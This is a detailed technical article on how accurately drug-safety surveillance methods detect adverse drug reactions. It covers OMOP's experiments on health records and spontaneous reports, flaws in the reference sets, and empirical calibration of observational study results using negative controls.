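Suppose FDA used the high-dimensional propensity score to screen 10,000 drug-outcome pairs, of which 100 were real harms. With a sensitivity of 5/9, it would find 56 of the harms and miss 44. With a false-alarm rate of 8/44, it would also flag 1,800 of the 9,900 harmless pairs. Only 56 of the 1,856 flags would be correct, a positive predictive value of 3%, so investigators would have to check about 33 flags for each real harm.

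Uncertainty about the specificity has little effect on this. At 92%, the upper end of its interval, there would still be about 800 false alarms and a PPV between 6% and 7%. At 67%, there would be about 3,200 false alarms.

Even with a higher threshold for flagging, most flags would be false alarms. When Ryan set each method's threshold so that it flagged 10% of the harmless pairs, the methods found between 9% and 33% of the real harms. In the search of 10,000 pairs, that would mean 990 false alarms and between 9 and 33 correct flags. The PPV would be about 3% for the best method and just under 1% for the worst, which is no better than picking pairs at random. To find 56 harms with only 56 false alarms, a method would need a specificity of 99.4%.

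### The second test: 399 pairs in five databases

OMOP's next experiment used many more drug-outcome pairs and fewer outcomes. *A Systematic Statistical Approach to Evaluating Evidence from Observational Studies* (Madigan, Stang and colleagues, 2013) describes 165 positive controls and 234 negative controls for four outcomes: acute kidney injury, acute liver injury, heart attack and bleeding in the upper digestive tract. For a positive control, the researchers looked for a warning on the drug's US label, a listing in a reference book on drug-induced disease, and no adequately sized study that contradicted the link. For a negative control, they looked for the absence of any such evidence of a link. Other researchers have since questioned some of the classifications.

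The team ran seven methods, in a total of 1,318 settings, on four claims databases and one set of EHRs. In each database, they scored only the pairs with enough patients to detect a relative risk of 1.25. These are the AUCs of the best analysis for each database and outcome.

| Database | People (millions) | Kidney injury | Liver injury | Heart attack | Digestive bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
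| Private insurance | 46.5 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| EHRs | 11.2 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Medicaid | 10.8 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Retirees with Medicare | 4.6 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Private insurance with laboratory results | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The perfect score for kidney injury in the smallest database is weak evidence. For that combination, the published coverage figures for several methods are 29%, 43%, 71% and 86%, which are 2/7, 3/7, 5/7 and 6/7 rounded to the nearest percent. This suggests that as few as seven negative controls had enough patients to be included.

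All 20 of the best analyses compared patients with themselves. Fifteen used the self-controlled cohort, which takes everyone who starts a drug and compares their rate of the outcome during treatment with their rate beforehand. Three used the self-controlled case series, which includes only people who had the outcome, and two used temporal pattern discovery.

The best of hundreds of scores is partly due to luck. Madigan and colleagues argue that their results are not inflated like a machine-learning score on its own training data, because the programs never used information about which pairs were real harms. But the researchers knew which pairs were real harms before they identified the best settings, which probably raised the scores in the table a little. This can't explain most of the result, because a single choice of settings for the self-controlled cohort came within 0.10 of the best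 self-controlled cohort result in 19 of the 20 combinations.

Most methods could do well on an outcome with some settings and produce an AUC close to 0.5 on the same outcome with others. An analyst who chose a good design but the wrong time at risk could therefore have done little better than guessing.

### Bias and coverage

Madigan and colleagues also used the negative controls to measure the error in the size of each estimate. Case-control studies and the self-controlled cohort tended to overestimate relative risks. New-user cohorts tended to underestimate them, which could hide a real harm. The self-controlled case series had the least bias.

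No method came close to 95% coverage. The self-controlled case series did best, with an average of 76%, so almost a quarter of its intervals excluded the true value instead of the expected 5%. Case-control studies averaged 63%, and the other five methods averaged about half or less. Fewer than a quarter of the intervals from temporal pattern discovery contained the true value.

Coverage was often worst in the largest database. For liver injury, the self-controlled cohort's intervals contained the true value 56% of the time in a database of 1.2 million privately insured people with laboratory results, but only 16% of the time in one of 46.5 million privately insured people. For case-control studies, coverage fell from 72% to 31%. With this many patients, even a slight bias can produce a very small p-value, so a very small p-value is weak evidence on its own.

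### Why self-controlled designs ranked the pairs best

Self-controlled designs cancel out fixed differences between people, such as family history. Cohort and case-control studies have to adjust for these differences, and the results suggest that the adjustments often failed.

The outcomes also favoured these designs, because all four can begin suddenly and the experiment included no cancers or other slow diseases.

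The new-user cohort was at a further disadvantage because OMOP chose its comparison groups by rule, such as taking the most common drug with the same use but from a different class. A specialist studying one drug would consider why doctors prefer it to the alternatives and might reject the drug the rule selected. OMOP's cohort results are a fair guide to automated screening of hundreds of pairs, but they may understate how well a carefully designed study of one pair can perform.

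OMOP also tested the methods on simulated patients, for whom the researchers could set the size of each drug's effect. Ryan and Schuemie (2013), in *Evaluating performance of risk identification methods through a large-scale simulation*, found that every design had an AUC above 0.90 when the drug at least doubled the risk, but that none separated the pairs perfectly when the effect was smaller. In the real databases, the case-control method's average AUC was only 0.54, probably both because many of the real harms were much smaller than a doubling and because real records contain problems that the simulation left out. Rofecoxib roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, so a harm of its size lies near the boundary between easy and difficult cases.

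### Did the results hold elsewhere?

Researchers repeated the second experiment in six databases of health records from Denmark, Italy and the Netherlands, using the same 399 pairs. Coste and colleagues compare the average AUCs at each method's best overall settings.

| Method | Five US databases | Six European databases |
|---|---|---|
| Self-controlled cohort | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Temporal pattern discovery | 0.75 | 0.67 |
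| Self-controlled case series | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| New-user cohort | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Longitudinal gamma Poisson shrinker | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Case-control | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Disproportionality analysis | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The longitudinal gamma Poisson shrinker compares the rate of an outcome in a drug's users with the rate in the whole database, and pulls ratios based on few cases towards 1. Like disproportionality analysis, it performed close to guessing on both continents. The three self-controlled methods again ranked highest, though with lower scores. Because the European experiment used OMOP's reference set, its results confirm that the ranking holds in a different health system, but any mistakes in the known answers would have affected both experiments.

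Tests with other sets of methods and pairs gave less consistent rankings. In an earlier comparison in seven European databases, AUCs were between 0.69 and 0.78, and the methods differed little. In French insurance claims covering 65 million people, case-control studies had an AUC of 0.90 for acute liver injury, compared with 0.59 in OMOP's databases. The French team combined OMOP's pairs with a European set, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a gap that large suggests that case-control studies failed in OMOP partly because of the data or the way OMOP ran them.

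The choice of database could also change the result for a particular drug. In *Evaluating the Impact of Database Heterogeneity on Observational Study Results*, Madigan, Ryan and colleagues (2013) tested the 53 pairs from the first experiment again, keeping the same design (either a cohort or a self-controlled case series) and changing only the database. The estimates for the same pair sometimes differed so much that a doctor would have drawn opposite conclusions from them. The team noted that published papers always name their database but do not discuss why the researchers chose it.

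Analysts measure this kind of disagreement with I², which estimates the share of variation between results that chance would not explain. *Exploration of Heterogeneity in Distributed Research Network Drug Safety Analyses* found values from 0%, where the databases differ no more than expected by chance, to 99%, where almost all of the variation reflects real differences between the databases or their patients. Values were generally lower for angioedema (0% to 71%) than for acute liver injury (74% to 91%), and the lowest value for bleeding was 78%.

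Such disagreement may help explain why the propensity-score method missed warfarin. When databases conflict, a random-effects meta-analysis produces a wider interval, which is more likely to include 1 even if the average estimate is well above it. The wider interval accurately reflects the conflict, but it can cause the method to miss a real harm.

Accuracy also varied between databases. In the first experiment, each method's AUC differed by 20% to 30% from one US database to another, probably partly because the databases differ in who is insured, how long they stay, and how completely doctors record diagnoses. An error rate measured in one database is therefore only a rough guide to the same method's error rate in another, which matters for a network like Sentinel that combines 13 partners.

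### How did spontaneous reports do on the same pairs?

Other researchers have since tested spontaneous reports on the pairs in OMOP's reference set. In *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) applied disproportionality analysis to more than 21 million reports that VigiBase had received by the end of 2019. This method had done little better than guessing in health records. Their basic analysis, which counted only drugs that the reporter suspected, missed 59 of the 165 real harms (a sensitivity of 64%) and wrongly flagged 17 of the 234 harmless pairs (a specificity of 93%).

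For a yes-or-no flag, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which here is 0.78. The best method in OMOP's US health records had an AUC of 0.81. The comparison is rough, partly because OMOP excluded pairs with too few patients while Khouri and colleagues scored all 399, but it gives no reason to think active surveillance was clearly more accurate.

The VigiBase result may overstate how well spontaneous reports detect harms, because many of the reports arrived after labels had begun to warn of the harm. When Khouri and colleagues counted only reports from the first five years after a drug's approval, the method missed 99 of the 165 harms, and sensitivity fell to 40%. It wrongly flagged only eight harmless pairs. Sensitivity fell partly because about half of the pairs had fewer than three reports in those years. This restricted analysis is more relevant to a regulator monitoring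 new drugs. OMOP's health-record tests have a similar weakness, because they also relied mostly on well-established harms.

Results from FDA's own reports were less favourable. Khouri and colleagues note that Harpaz and colleagues found lower accuracy in 2013 when they tested several methods on about 5 million FDA reports with the same reference set. Khouri and colleagues suggest that their own results were better because VigiBase had more reports and their outcome definitions were broader. *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* gives AUCs of 0.60 and 0.62 for two standard methods on 158 of OMOP's pairs, using FDA reports from 2004 to 2009. A new method that added information about the drugs' pharmacology reached only 0.63.

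How analysts handled the reports mattered as much as it did for health records. Khouri and colleagues ran seven versions of their analysis, including one restricted to serious cases and another that also counted other drugs the patient was taking. About 60% of the pairs produced a signal in some versions but not in others. Real harms typically produced a signal in five of the seven versions, while harmless pairs typically produced none. The team therefore recommends running a fixed set of analyses and reporting all of them, because agreement between them is evidence of a real effect.

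On these pairs, scores ranged from about 0.60 to 0.78 for spontaneous reports, and average scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.81 for health records. The choice of method and settings affected the scores more than the choice between reports and records. Health records show how many people took a drug, which spontaneous reports do not, but OMOP's coverage results show that risk estimates from health records were often wrong.

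### What an AUC above 0.8 tells a regulator

Madigan and colleagues call the best AUCs in the 399-pair experiment promising, and at least as good as those of many diagnostic tests in routine medical use. But doctors usually order tests for patients who already have symptoms, while a regulator screening thousands of pairs has no such reason to suspect most of them.

With an AUC of 0.8, a randomly chosen harmless pair scores at least as high as a randomly chosen real harm 20% of the time. In a search with 9,900 harmless pairs, an average of 1,980 would therefore rank at or above a real harm. Investigators who checked the list from the top would find real harms sooner than if they picked pairs at random, but many of those harms would be far down the list.

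An AUC does not determine the error rates at a particular threshold, but a simple model gives a rough estimate. Suppose the scores of harmless pairs and real harms follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres d standard deviations apart. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.8 gives d = 1.19. For a specificity of 95%, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless pairs' curve, so the sensitivity is Φ(1.19 − 1.645), or 32%. Among 10,000 pairs with 100 real harms, the method would find 32 harms and raise 495 false alarms, a PPV of 6%. At a specificity of 99%, it would find 13 harms and raise 99 false alarms, a PPV of 12%.

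The same methods are more useful when there is already a reason for suspicion. Ryan imagines a sceptic who gives a suspected harm a 10% chance of being real, someone undecided at 50%, and an enthusiast at 90%. With the error rates of the high-dimensional propensity score, a flag would raise these chances to about 25%, 75% and 96%. If the method did not flag the harm, the undecided person's estimate would fall only from 50% to 35%, so a negative result from a method with these error rates is weak reassurance that a drug is safe.

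A high AUC also does not show that the estimated risk is the right size. The self-controlled cohort method had the best average AUC in both the United States and Europe, but Ryan, Schuemie and Madigan (2013), in *Empirical performance of a self-controlled cohort method*, found its estimates highly biased. They concluded that it showed promise for telling real harms from harmless drug-outcome pairs but might not be suitable for measuring the size of a risk without substantial correction.

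These scores also don't show how early a method would detect a harm. OMOP's researchers analysed several years of records at once, whereas evidence on a new drug builds up slowly. In OMOP's 2011 results, most methods ranked the pairs less accurately when few people took the drug, as is usually the case just after approval. Ryan warned that the measured accuracy might be optimistic for this reason. Of the 101 studies that Coste and colleagues reviewed, only one examined how quickly health records could produce a signal.

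## Were OMOP's known answers correct?

Every error rate from OMOP's experiments depends on its reference set. If the set lists a drug-outcome pair as harmless but the drug does cause the outcome, the researchers count a method's correct flag as a false alarm.

### How the 399 pairs were chosen

In *Defining a Reference Set to Support Methodological Research in Drug Safety*, Ryan, Schuemie and colleagues explain that they reviewed the medical literature and used software to search drug labels for the four outcomes. They took expert judgement from the reference book on drug-induced disease. The set covers 181 drugs, including antibiotics, antidepressants and blood-pressure medicines, according to Khouri and colleagues. Two of the outcomes, heart attacks and digestive bleeding, are common even in people who take no drugs. The other two involve the liver and kidneys, which matter because they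 clear drugs from the body.

Randomised trials supported most of the positive controls for kidney injury and bleeding, but most of those for liver injury and heart attack were supported only by published case reports, which describe individual patients. *Generalized enrichment analysis improves the detection of adverse drug events*, a study that reused OMOP's set, gives counts for 374 of the 399 pairs. Among its 159 positive controls, 79 concern liver injury and 33 concern heart attack. If more than half of each group had only case reports, then at least 57 of the 159, over a third, had no stronger evidence.

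Negative controls are harder to establish, because researchers seldom publish proof that a drug does not cause something. *Method Validity*, a chapter of OHDSI's handbook, acknowledges that the network's researchers often treat a lack of evidence for a link as evidence that there is none. This is reasonable when many people have studied both the drug and the outcome, since someone would probably have noticed a link. If the drug is completely new, a lack of evidence more likely means that nobody has looked for a link.

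Negative controls are also scarce in later collections. In *A Data-Driven Reference Standard for Adverse Drug Reaction (RS-ADR) Signal Assessment*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) combined several sources into a set with 141,729 positive pairs but only 2,330 negative ones.

### Real harms among the negative controls

In 2016 three drug-safety researchers searched the literature for evidence against OMOP's negative controls. They found that OMOP had treated case reports inconsistently. A drug-outcome pair linked only by case reports counted as a positive control if the reference book cited those reports, but could count as a negative control if it didn't.

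They examined 233 negative controls and concluded that 21 (9%) failed OMOP's own criteria. For another 19, they found case reports or observational studies linking the drug to the outcome, bringing the total to 40 (17%). The criticism is stronger for the 21, because case reports may describe coincidences and observational studies may be confounded.

OMOP's classification of the antibiotic gatifloxacin as a negative control for liver injury is doubtful. Six closely related antibiotics are positive controls for the same outcome, and doctors published a possible case of liver failure from gatifloxacin in 2002.

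Listing real harms as negative controls can change a method's measured specificity. Suppose a method flags 70% of real harms and 10% of harmless pairs, and 10 of the 100 pairs listed as negative controls are real harms. The method would flag 7 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90, so its measured specificity would be 84% instead of 90%.

| True status of the "negative" controls | Pairs | Flagged | Not flagged |
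|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| Real harm | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 16 | 84 |

The method's true specificity is 90%, but the researchers would measure 84%. With 17 real harms among the 100, they would measure about 80%. Mislabelling can also make a method look better than it is. If this one had missed all ten real harms in the first example, the researchers would have counted those misses as correct answers and measured a specificity of 91%.

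The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much mislabelling could have lowered the AUCs. A positive control and a mislabelled negative control are both real harms, so the positive control should score higher only half the time. If a share w of the negative controls is mislabelled, the measured AUC is (1 − w) × the true AUC + 0.5w. With w at 17%, the self-controlled cohort's average of 0.81 in the US databases would correspond to a true AUC of about 0.87. The case-control method's 0.54 would rise only to 0.55. Mislabelling could therefore have made good methods look somewhat worse, but it would not explain a poor method's low AUC.

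Mislabelled controls matter more for coverage. Suppose 17% of the negative controls were real harms, and every confidence interval for those pairs correctly excluded a relative risk of 1. A perfect method would then appear to have a coverage of 0.83 × 95%, or 79%. In this worst case, mislabelling could explain nearly all of the shortfall for the self-controlled case series, whose coverage averaged 76%, but not the lower coverage of the other methods.

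Errors among the positive controls are harder to allow for. A doctor may blame a drug for liver damage that the patient's infection caused, and publish a case report. Insurance claims would show the same association, because people with that infection receive the drug. A method that failed to remove this confounding would then be scored as correctly detecting a harm. More than a third of the positive controls rested on case reports, so some of the measured sensitivity may come from confounding.

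### Old harms and new ones

Other critics argued in 2014 that even a correctly labelled set could mislead, because OMOP's positive controls were mostly reactions that doctors already knew about. They gave the example of narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in children and adolescents who had received the influenza vaccine Pandemrix. VigiBase contained three such reports when Sweden's drug regulator made the suspicion public in August 2010. By June 2014 it contained 752, enough for almost any method to flag the link.

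Testing methods on established rather than emerging harms can even reverse their ranking. Simply counting reports identified real harms better than disproportionality analysis did when the test used reactions already listed in European product information. Disproportionality analysis did better on safety signals that were still new at the end of 2004, using only the reports available then.

Health records have a similar problem, because doctors change how they prescribe a drug once they know its risks. In UK records, patients had unusually few digestive bleeds in the months before they first received naproxen, which is known to cause such bleeds. Doctors presumably avoided prescribing it to anyone who had recently bled.

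Suppose these patients normally have 4 bleeds per 10,000 people a month, and naproxen raises this to 6, a relative risk of 1.5. If doctors' caution lowers the rate before treatment to 2, a method that compares each patient's time before and after the first prescription gives a relative risk of 3. In a cohort study, the same caution can hide the harm, because patients prone to bleeding receive the comparison drug instead. Both effects favour self-controlled designs, so part of their advantage in OMOP's experiments may not carry over to new drugs, whose risks doctors don't yet know.

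This criticism concerns OMOP's results for sensitivity and AUC. Sensitivity dropped when Khouri and colleagues used only early reports, which suggests that the effect can be large. The criticism hardly affects the results for false alarms and coverage, which came from the negative controls.

A recent experiment shows how well documented OMOP's answers have become. In *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025) entered the names of OMOP's drugs into Gemma 2, a language model from Google, and trained a simple classifier to predict each drug's label from the model's internal activity. Without using patient records, the classifier reached AUCs ranging from 0.90 for liver injury to 0.96 for bleeding. These scores are not directly comparable with those of the surveillance methods, because the classifier had learned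 from some of OMOP's pairs before it was tested on others. Still, they suggest that a method could score well on this set without being able to find an unknown harm.

### Reference sets with dates

Researchers have responded by recording when each harm became known. An analyst can then test whether a method would have detected the harm using only data from before that date.

*A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* used safety-related label changes that the FDA approved in 2013 to the boxed warning, the warnings and precautions, or the list of adverse reactions. For each change, the researchers recorded the drug, the event, the date and the section of the label. They included only drugs taken as tablets or capsules, because suitable negative controls for injections and creams were hard to find. The reference standard contains 62 positive and 75 negative controls, covering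 44 drugs and 38 events.

Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, built a newer set from 69 drugs that FDA approved in 2015 and 2016 and whose labels gained new safety information within two years of launch. They applied disproportionality analysis to reports that FDA had received by the end of 2019. The standard version detected 50.1% of the real harms, and 16.1% of its flags were correct. A new version that also used reports of medically similar events detected 57.0% and flagged harms more than five months earlier on average, but only 14.5% of its flags were correct.

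On OMOP's set, by contrast, 106 of the 123 pairs (86%) that Khouri and colleagues flagged in their basic analysis were real harms. Much of the gap probably comes from the mix of pairs, since OMOP deliberately chose harms for 41% of its set. Some of the apparent false alarms may also be harms that drug labels did not yet list.

Label changes are an imperfect standard for comparing data sources because FDA often changes a label in response to spontaneous reports, which gives methods based on those reports an advantage. Haguinet and colleagues chose the years 2015 to 2019 partly to match the data available from Sentinel, so that researchers could test health records on the same harms. Their results cover only spontaneous reports.

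### Matching the controls to the design

OMOP also ran each design in a standard form on every pair, whether or not it suited the question. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* criticises earlier tests for ignoring that a design can be valid for some drugs and outcomes but not others.

Standard settings are a fair test of automated screening, but a poor score could mean that a design is weak or that the researchers applied it to the wrong questions. The 2025 study addressed this by testing the self-controlled case series only on pairs that should suit that design.

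Its researchers chose seven antibiotics, which people take in short courses, and 30 outcomes that the method should handle well. They took 104 positive controls from the drugs' UK labels. They also used 58 negative controls, for which the outcome could not appear on the label of any drug in the same class. Amnesia, for example, is a listed side effect of moxifloxacin but of no macrolide antibiotic, so it served as a negative control for all the macrolides. This rule would have excluded a pair like gatifloxacin and liver injury from the negative controls.

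The team used two years of US insurance claims and counted the 30 days after each prescription as time at risk. They also tried dividing each rate ratio by that of another antibiotic with similar uses. These results are for pairs with enough data.

| Database and comparison drug | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance, none | 73% | 68% |
| Commercial insurance, amoxicillin | 45% | 84% |
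| Medicare, none | 72% | 62% |
| Medicare, amoxicillin | 44% | 83% |

Without a comparison drug, the method wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless pairs, even though the researchers had picked pairs to suit it. Its AUC was 0.71 in the commercial data and 0.67 in Medicare, slightly below the best results for the same design in earlier tests. But those earlier results came from the best of many combinations of settings, whereas this study fixed one combination in advance, as a working surveillance system would have to. Picking pairs to suit the method may therefore have helped, but it did not make the method accurate.

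Adding amoxicillin removed about half of the false alarms but also the signals for many real harms. One likely reason is that antibiotics share side effects, which cancel out when the analyst compares one with another. The wording of drug labels may also explain some of the missed harms. For instance, fluoroquinolone labels mention tendinitis in general, but most cases affect the Achilles tendon, so counting tendinitis in all tendons dilutes the effect.

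Choosing controls to suit a method can decide which method looks best. Kontsioti, Maskell and Pirmohamed (2023), in *Exploring the impact of design criteria for reference sets on performance evaluation*, tested 14 ways of restricting a reference set for harmful drug interactions, using three detection methods on FDA's spontaneous reports. Some restrictions hardly affected the methods' scores, but others, such as keeping only common events or only especially serious ones, changed them by different amounts and sometimes in opposite directions. Kontsioti and colleagues recommend large, varied sets and a stated justification for any restriction. A set like the one for antibiotics is therefore good evidence about one design used for short treatments, but poor evidence for ranking that design against others.

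### Adding simulated events to real records

None of these sets shows how large a harm is. Ryan and colleagues found that published estimates for the same positive control varied too much for OMOP to assign it a true relative risk. The researchers could therefore measure coverage only on the negative controls.

Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with a negative control and adding simulated events to the real records. If 10,000 people take a harmless drug and 50 of them have the outcome while on it, adding 50 more events during treatment creates a true relative risk of 2. A method that then produces an interval of 1.1 to 1.7 correctly flags the pair but misses the true value.

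The simulated events have to resemble real ones. If the researchers scattered them at random among the drug's users, they would weaken the link between the outcome and risk factors such as age, making the test too easy. They can assign more events to older and sicker patients, but only using what the records contain, so unrecorded smoking cannot affect who gets them. A method may therefore do better on simulated harms than on real ones with the same relative risk.

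### Trial results as known answers

Randomised trials provide answers that do not depend on drug labels or case reports. *Using public clinical trial reports to evaluate observational study methods* (2020) built a reference set from results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register of trials. Each control compares two drugs for one outcome. The researchers classified each control as positive or negative from the trial results, using a statistical rule that fixed the expected share of false positives in advance. They then tested eleven observational methods on the same comparisons.

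Methods that adjusted for propensity scores did significantly better than unadjusted methods. Steinberg (2020) reports in a poster on the work that the observational studies had fairly high precision (positive predictive value) but low recall (sensitivity). When a database study found a difference between two drugs, it was usually right, but it often missed differences that the trials had found. A regulator would therefore have more reason to trust such a study when it flags a difference than when it finds none.

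A drug may affect trial participants and ordinary patients differently, so a database study can be correct and still disagree with the trial. Some of the misses may be correct results of this kind, and counting them as errors would, on average, make the methods look worse than they are.

Emulating trials one at a time can reduce that problem. In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, Wang and colleagues (2023) emulated 32 trials in insurance claims. An emulation applies the trial's entry criteria to the records, compares the same treatments and counts the same outcome. Some features are hard to copy, such as a placebo or a dose that doctors rarely prescribe. A disagreement between a trial and its emulation is therefore better evidence of bias when the emulation closely matches the trial.

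Because most trials are too small to detect rare harms, a reference set based on their results will contain few of them.

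## Can measured error be used to correct later results?

Researchers built reference sets to grade methods, but analysts can also use the errors measured with these sets to correct the result of a new study. If an analysis gives harmless drugs an average relative risk of 1.25, a result of 1.25 for the drug under study is no evidence of harm, however small its p-value. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones*, a study of whether a class of antibiotics damages the body's main artery, found a similar bias. Its negative controls, drugs that should have had no effect, had average rate ratios of 1.18, 1.21 and 1.31 in the three databases.

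Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, turned this idea into a procedure known as empirical calibration.

### How the calibration works

Analysts first choose negative controls related to the study question, typically 50 to 100. They can keep the outcome and substitute other drugs, or keep the drug and substitute other outcomes. OHDSI recommends controls that are common in the data and do not overlap, so "ingrown nail" and "ingrown nail of foot" should not both be on the list. The controls also need some potential for bias. The last digit of a patient's social security number cannot cause a heart attack, but it is useless as a control because it is effectively random, so no confounding could affect it.

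The analysts then run the planned analysis on every control and take the natural logarithm of each relative risk. The true value is always 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. If chance were the only source of error, the estimates would scatter around 0 about as widely as their standard errors predict. In practice they usually scatter more widely, and often around a different centre. The analysts describe this systematic error with a normal distribution whose mean, m, is the average bias and whose standard deviation, s, shows how much the bias varies between controls.

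Analysts have to exclude random variation from s. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.25 and each had a standard error of 0.15, s would be √(0.25² − 0.15²), or 0.2. Real controls have different standard errors, so analysts use maximum likelihood, which finds the values of m and s that make the observed estimates most probable.

Finally, they judge the new result against this distribution instead of against an error of zero:

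z = (log RR − m) / √(s² + SE²)

RR is the new relative risk and SE is the standard error of its logarithm. An ordinary significance test is the special case in which m and s are both 0. For example, if RR is 1.5 and SE is 0.15, the logarithm of RR is 0.405, so the ordinary z is 2.70 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.007. If the negative controls gave m = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the calibrated z is 0.305 ÷ 0.25, or 1.22, and p is about 0.22.

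More patients would reduce SE but not s. With unlimited data, the same relative risk would still have a p-value of 0.13, and a relative risk between 1 and 1.64 could not reach significance.

### Three published analyses, repeated on harmless drugs

Schuemie's team tested the procedure by replicating three published analyses as closely as they could in other databases. One was a cohort study of isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, and liver injury. The other two, a case-control study and a self-controlled case series, examined antidepressants and bleeding in the upper digestive tract. The team replicated these two for the antidepressant sertraline. They then ran each analysis on drugs they believed did not cause the outcome.

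| | Isoniazid, cohort | Sertraline, case-control | Sertraline, self-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk ratio | 4.0 (2.7 to 6.0) | 2.2 (1.9 to 2.5) | 2.1 (1.8 to 2.4) |
| Significant negative controls, before calibration | 17 of 34 | 33 of 46 | 33 of 46 |
| Significant negative controls, after calibration | 2 of 34 | 5 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| m | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| s | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
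| Calibrated p-value for the drug studied | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

All three estimates had an ordinary p-value below 0.001, but only the isoniazid result remained significant after calibration. In the case-control analysis, m = 0.90 means that a harmless drug typically appeared to multiply the risk of bleeding by about 2.5, so sertraline's estimate of 2.2 was unremarkable. The cohort analysis had almost no bias on average, yet half of its controls gave significant results. Its errors were large but went in both directions, so an analyst who checked only the average would have missed them.

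The calibrated results do not rule out that sertraline raises the risk. With the case-control design, an estimate has to exceed 4.9 to count as significant, however large the database is. If a drug truly doubled the risk and the usual bias multiplied its estimate by 2.5, the result would be about 4.9, so the design would have only an even chance of flagging the drug.

Schuemie and colleagues also measured the case-control design's bias without six control drugs that doctors prescribe for ulcers or for anaemia, which bleeding can cause. Specialists would arguably not have used the design for these drugs, because confounding by indication was likely. Removing them lowered the average bias only from 0.90 to 0.76, which still more than doubles the apparent risk.

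The same paper makes a much broader estimate, that at least 54% of significant findings in the literature would lose their significance. The team used software to extract results from the abstracts of 4,970 observational studies, and 82% of the estimates were significant. When the team recalculated the p-values with m = 0 and s = 0.25, only 38% were. With m and s both at 0.5, only 14% were. But nobody had measured the bias in those studies, so the 54% depends on the assumed values, and a finding that loses significance may still be true. An s of 0.25 is fairly cautious because it is smaller than the spread in any of the three repeated analyses, although three analyses are little evidence for judging thousands of studies.

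### Correcting the confidence interval

A regulator also needs to know how large a harm is. To calibrate a confidence interval, analysts need to know whether the bias changes with the size of the true effect. According to OHDSI's *Empirical calibration of confidence intervals*, they can either assume, for example, that the bias is the same at every size, or measure it with positive controls. If the bias is constant, the analyst subtracts m from the logarithm of the relative risk and uses √(s² + SE²) as the standard error. In the worked example, this lowers the estimate from 1.5 to 1.36 and widens the interval from 1.12–2.01 to 0.83–2.22.

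In *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies*, Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2018) made positive controls by adding simulated events to the records of negative controls. They replicated the two antidepressant analyses again, along with two studies comparing the blood thinners dabigatran and warfarin. These figures show how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

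| Analysis | No effect: before | No effect: after | Fourfold risk: before | Fourfold risk: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners, no adjustment for confounding | 47% | 98% | 22% | 98% |
| Blood thinners, propensity scores | 88% | 94% | 84% | 96% |
| Antidepressants, case-control | 30% | 96% | 6% | 91% |
| Antidepressants, self-controlled | 60% | 92% | 38% | 94% |

The original blood-thinner studies reached opposite conclusions about digestive bleeding. The unadjusted study implied that dabigatran cut the risk by more than half (a ratio of 0.46), while the propensity-score study found an increase (1.28, with an interval of 1.14 to 1.44). Calibration greatly widened the interval for the replication of the unadjusted study but hardly changed the interval for the other replication. Much of the apparent conflict came from the unadjusted study, whose uncalibrated interval made it look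 far more precise than it was.

### The 2020 benchmark

OHDSI published a much larger test in 2020. Its researchers assembled 200 negative controls and made 600 positive controls from them by adding simulated events. They ran 28 versions of five designs in four databases, three American and one Japanese, with and without calibration.

In most settings, only about half of the uncalibrated 95% intervals contained the true value. One negative control paired the painkiller diclofenac with ingrowing nails, so the true ratio was assumed to be 1. A cohort study that matched patients on propensity scores gave a ratio of 1.08 (0.99 to 1.19), while a case-control study in the same insurance claims gave 1.64 (1.59 to 1.68), a narrower interval that is far from 1. Across the controls in that database, the intervals contained the true value 73% of the time for this version of the cohort design and 22%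 of the time for this version of the case-control design.

Calibration brought coverage close to 95% for most methods. It also corrected much of an error that the researchers had not anticipated. In the American database of electronic health records, many patients' files began years before their first recorded diagnosis or prescription. The self-controlled case series treated those empty years as time without drugs or illness, which made the usual rate of illness look too low and the drugs look dangerous. The negative controls had the same gap in their data, so their estimates were also too high, which made it possible for calibration to correct for the bias.

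Calibration made the results less precise. In the American commercial claims, the most precise method after calibration was a self-controlled case series adjusted for age and season. Its average precision of 22.15 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.21, so an estimated relative risk of 1.5 would have an interval of roughly 0.99 to 2.3. The researchers had counted only controls with enough patients to detect a relative risk of 1.25 if chance were the only source of error. Once they allowed for bias, even the most precise method would often have been unable to confirm a 50% increase in risk.

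Calibration also does little to help a method tell real harms from harmless pairs. Subtracting the same m from every estimate leaves their order unchanged, so the AUC stays the same. Calibration doesn't solve the problem of wide searches either, because a perfectly calibrated test at the usual 5% level would still flag about 250 of every 10,000 harmless pairs as harmful.

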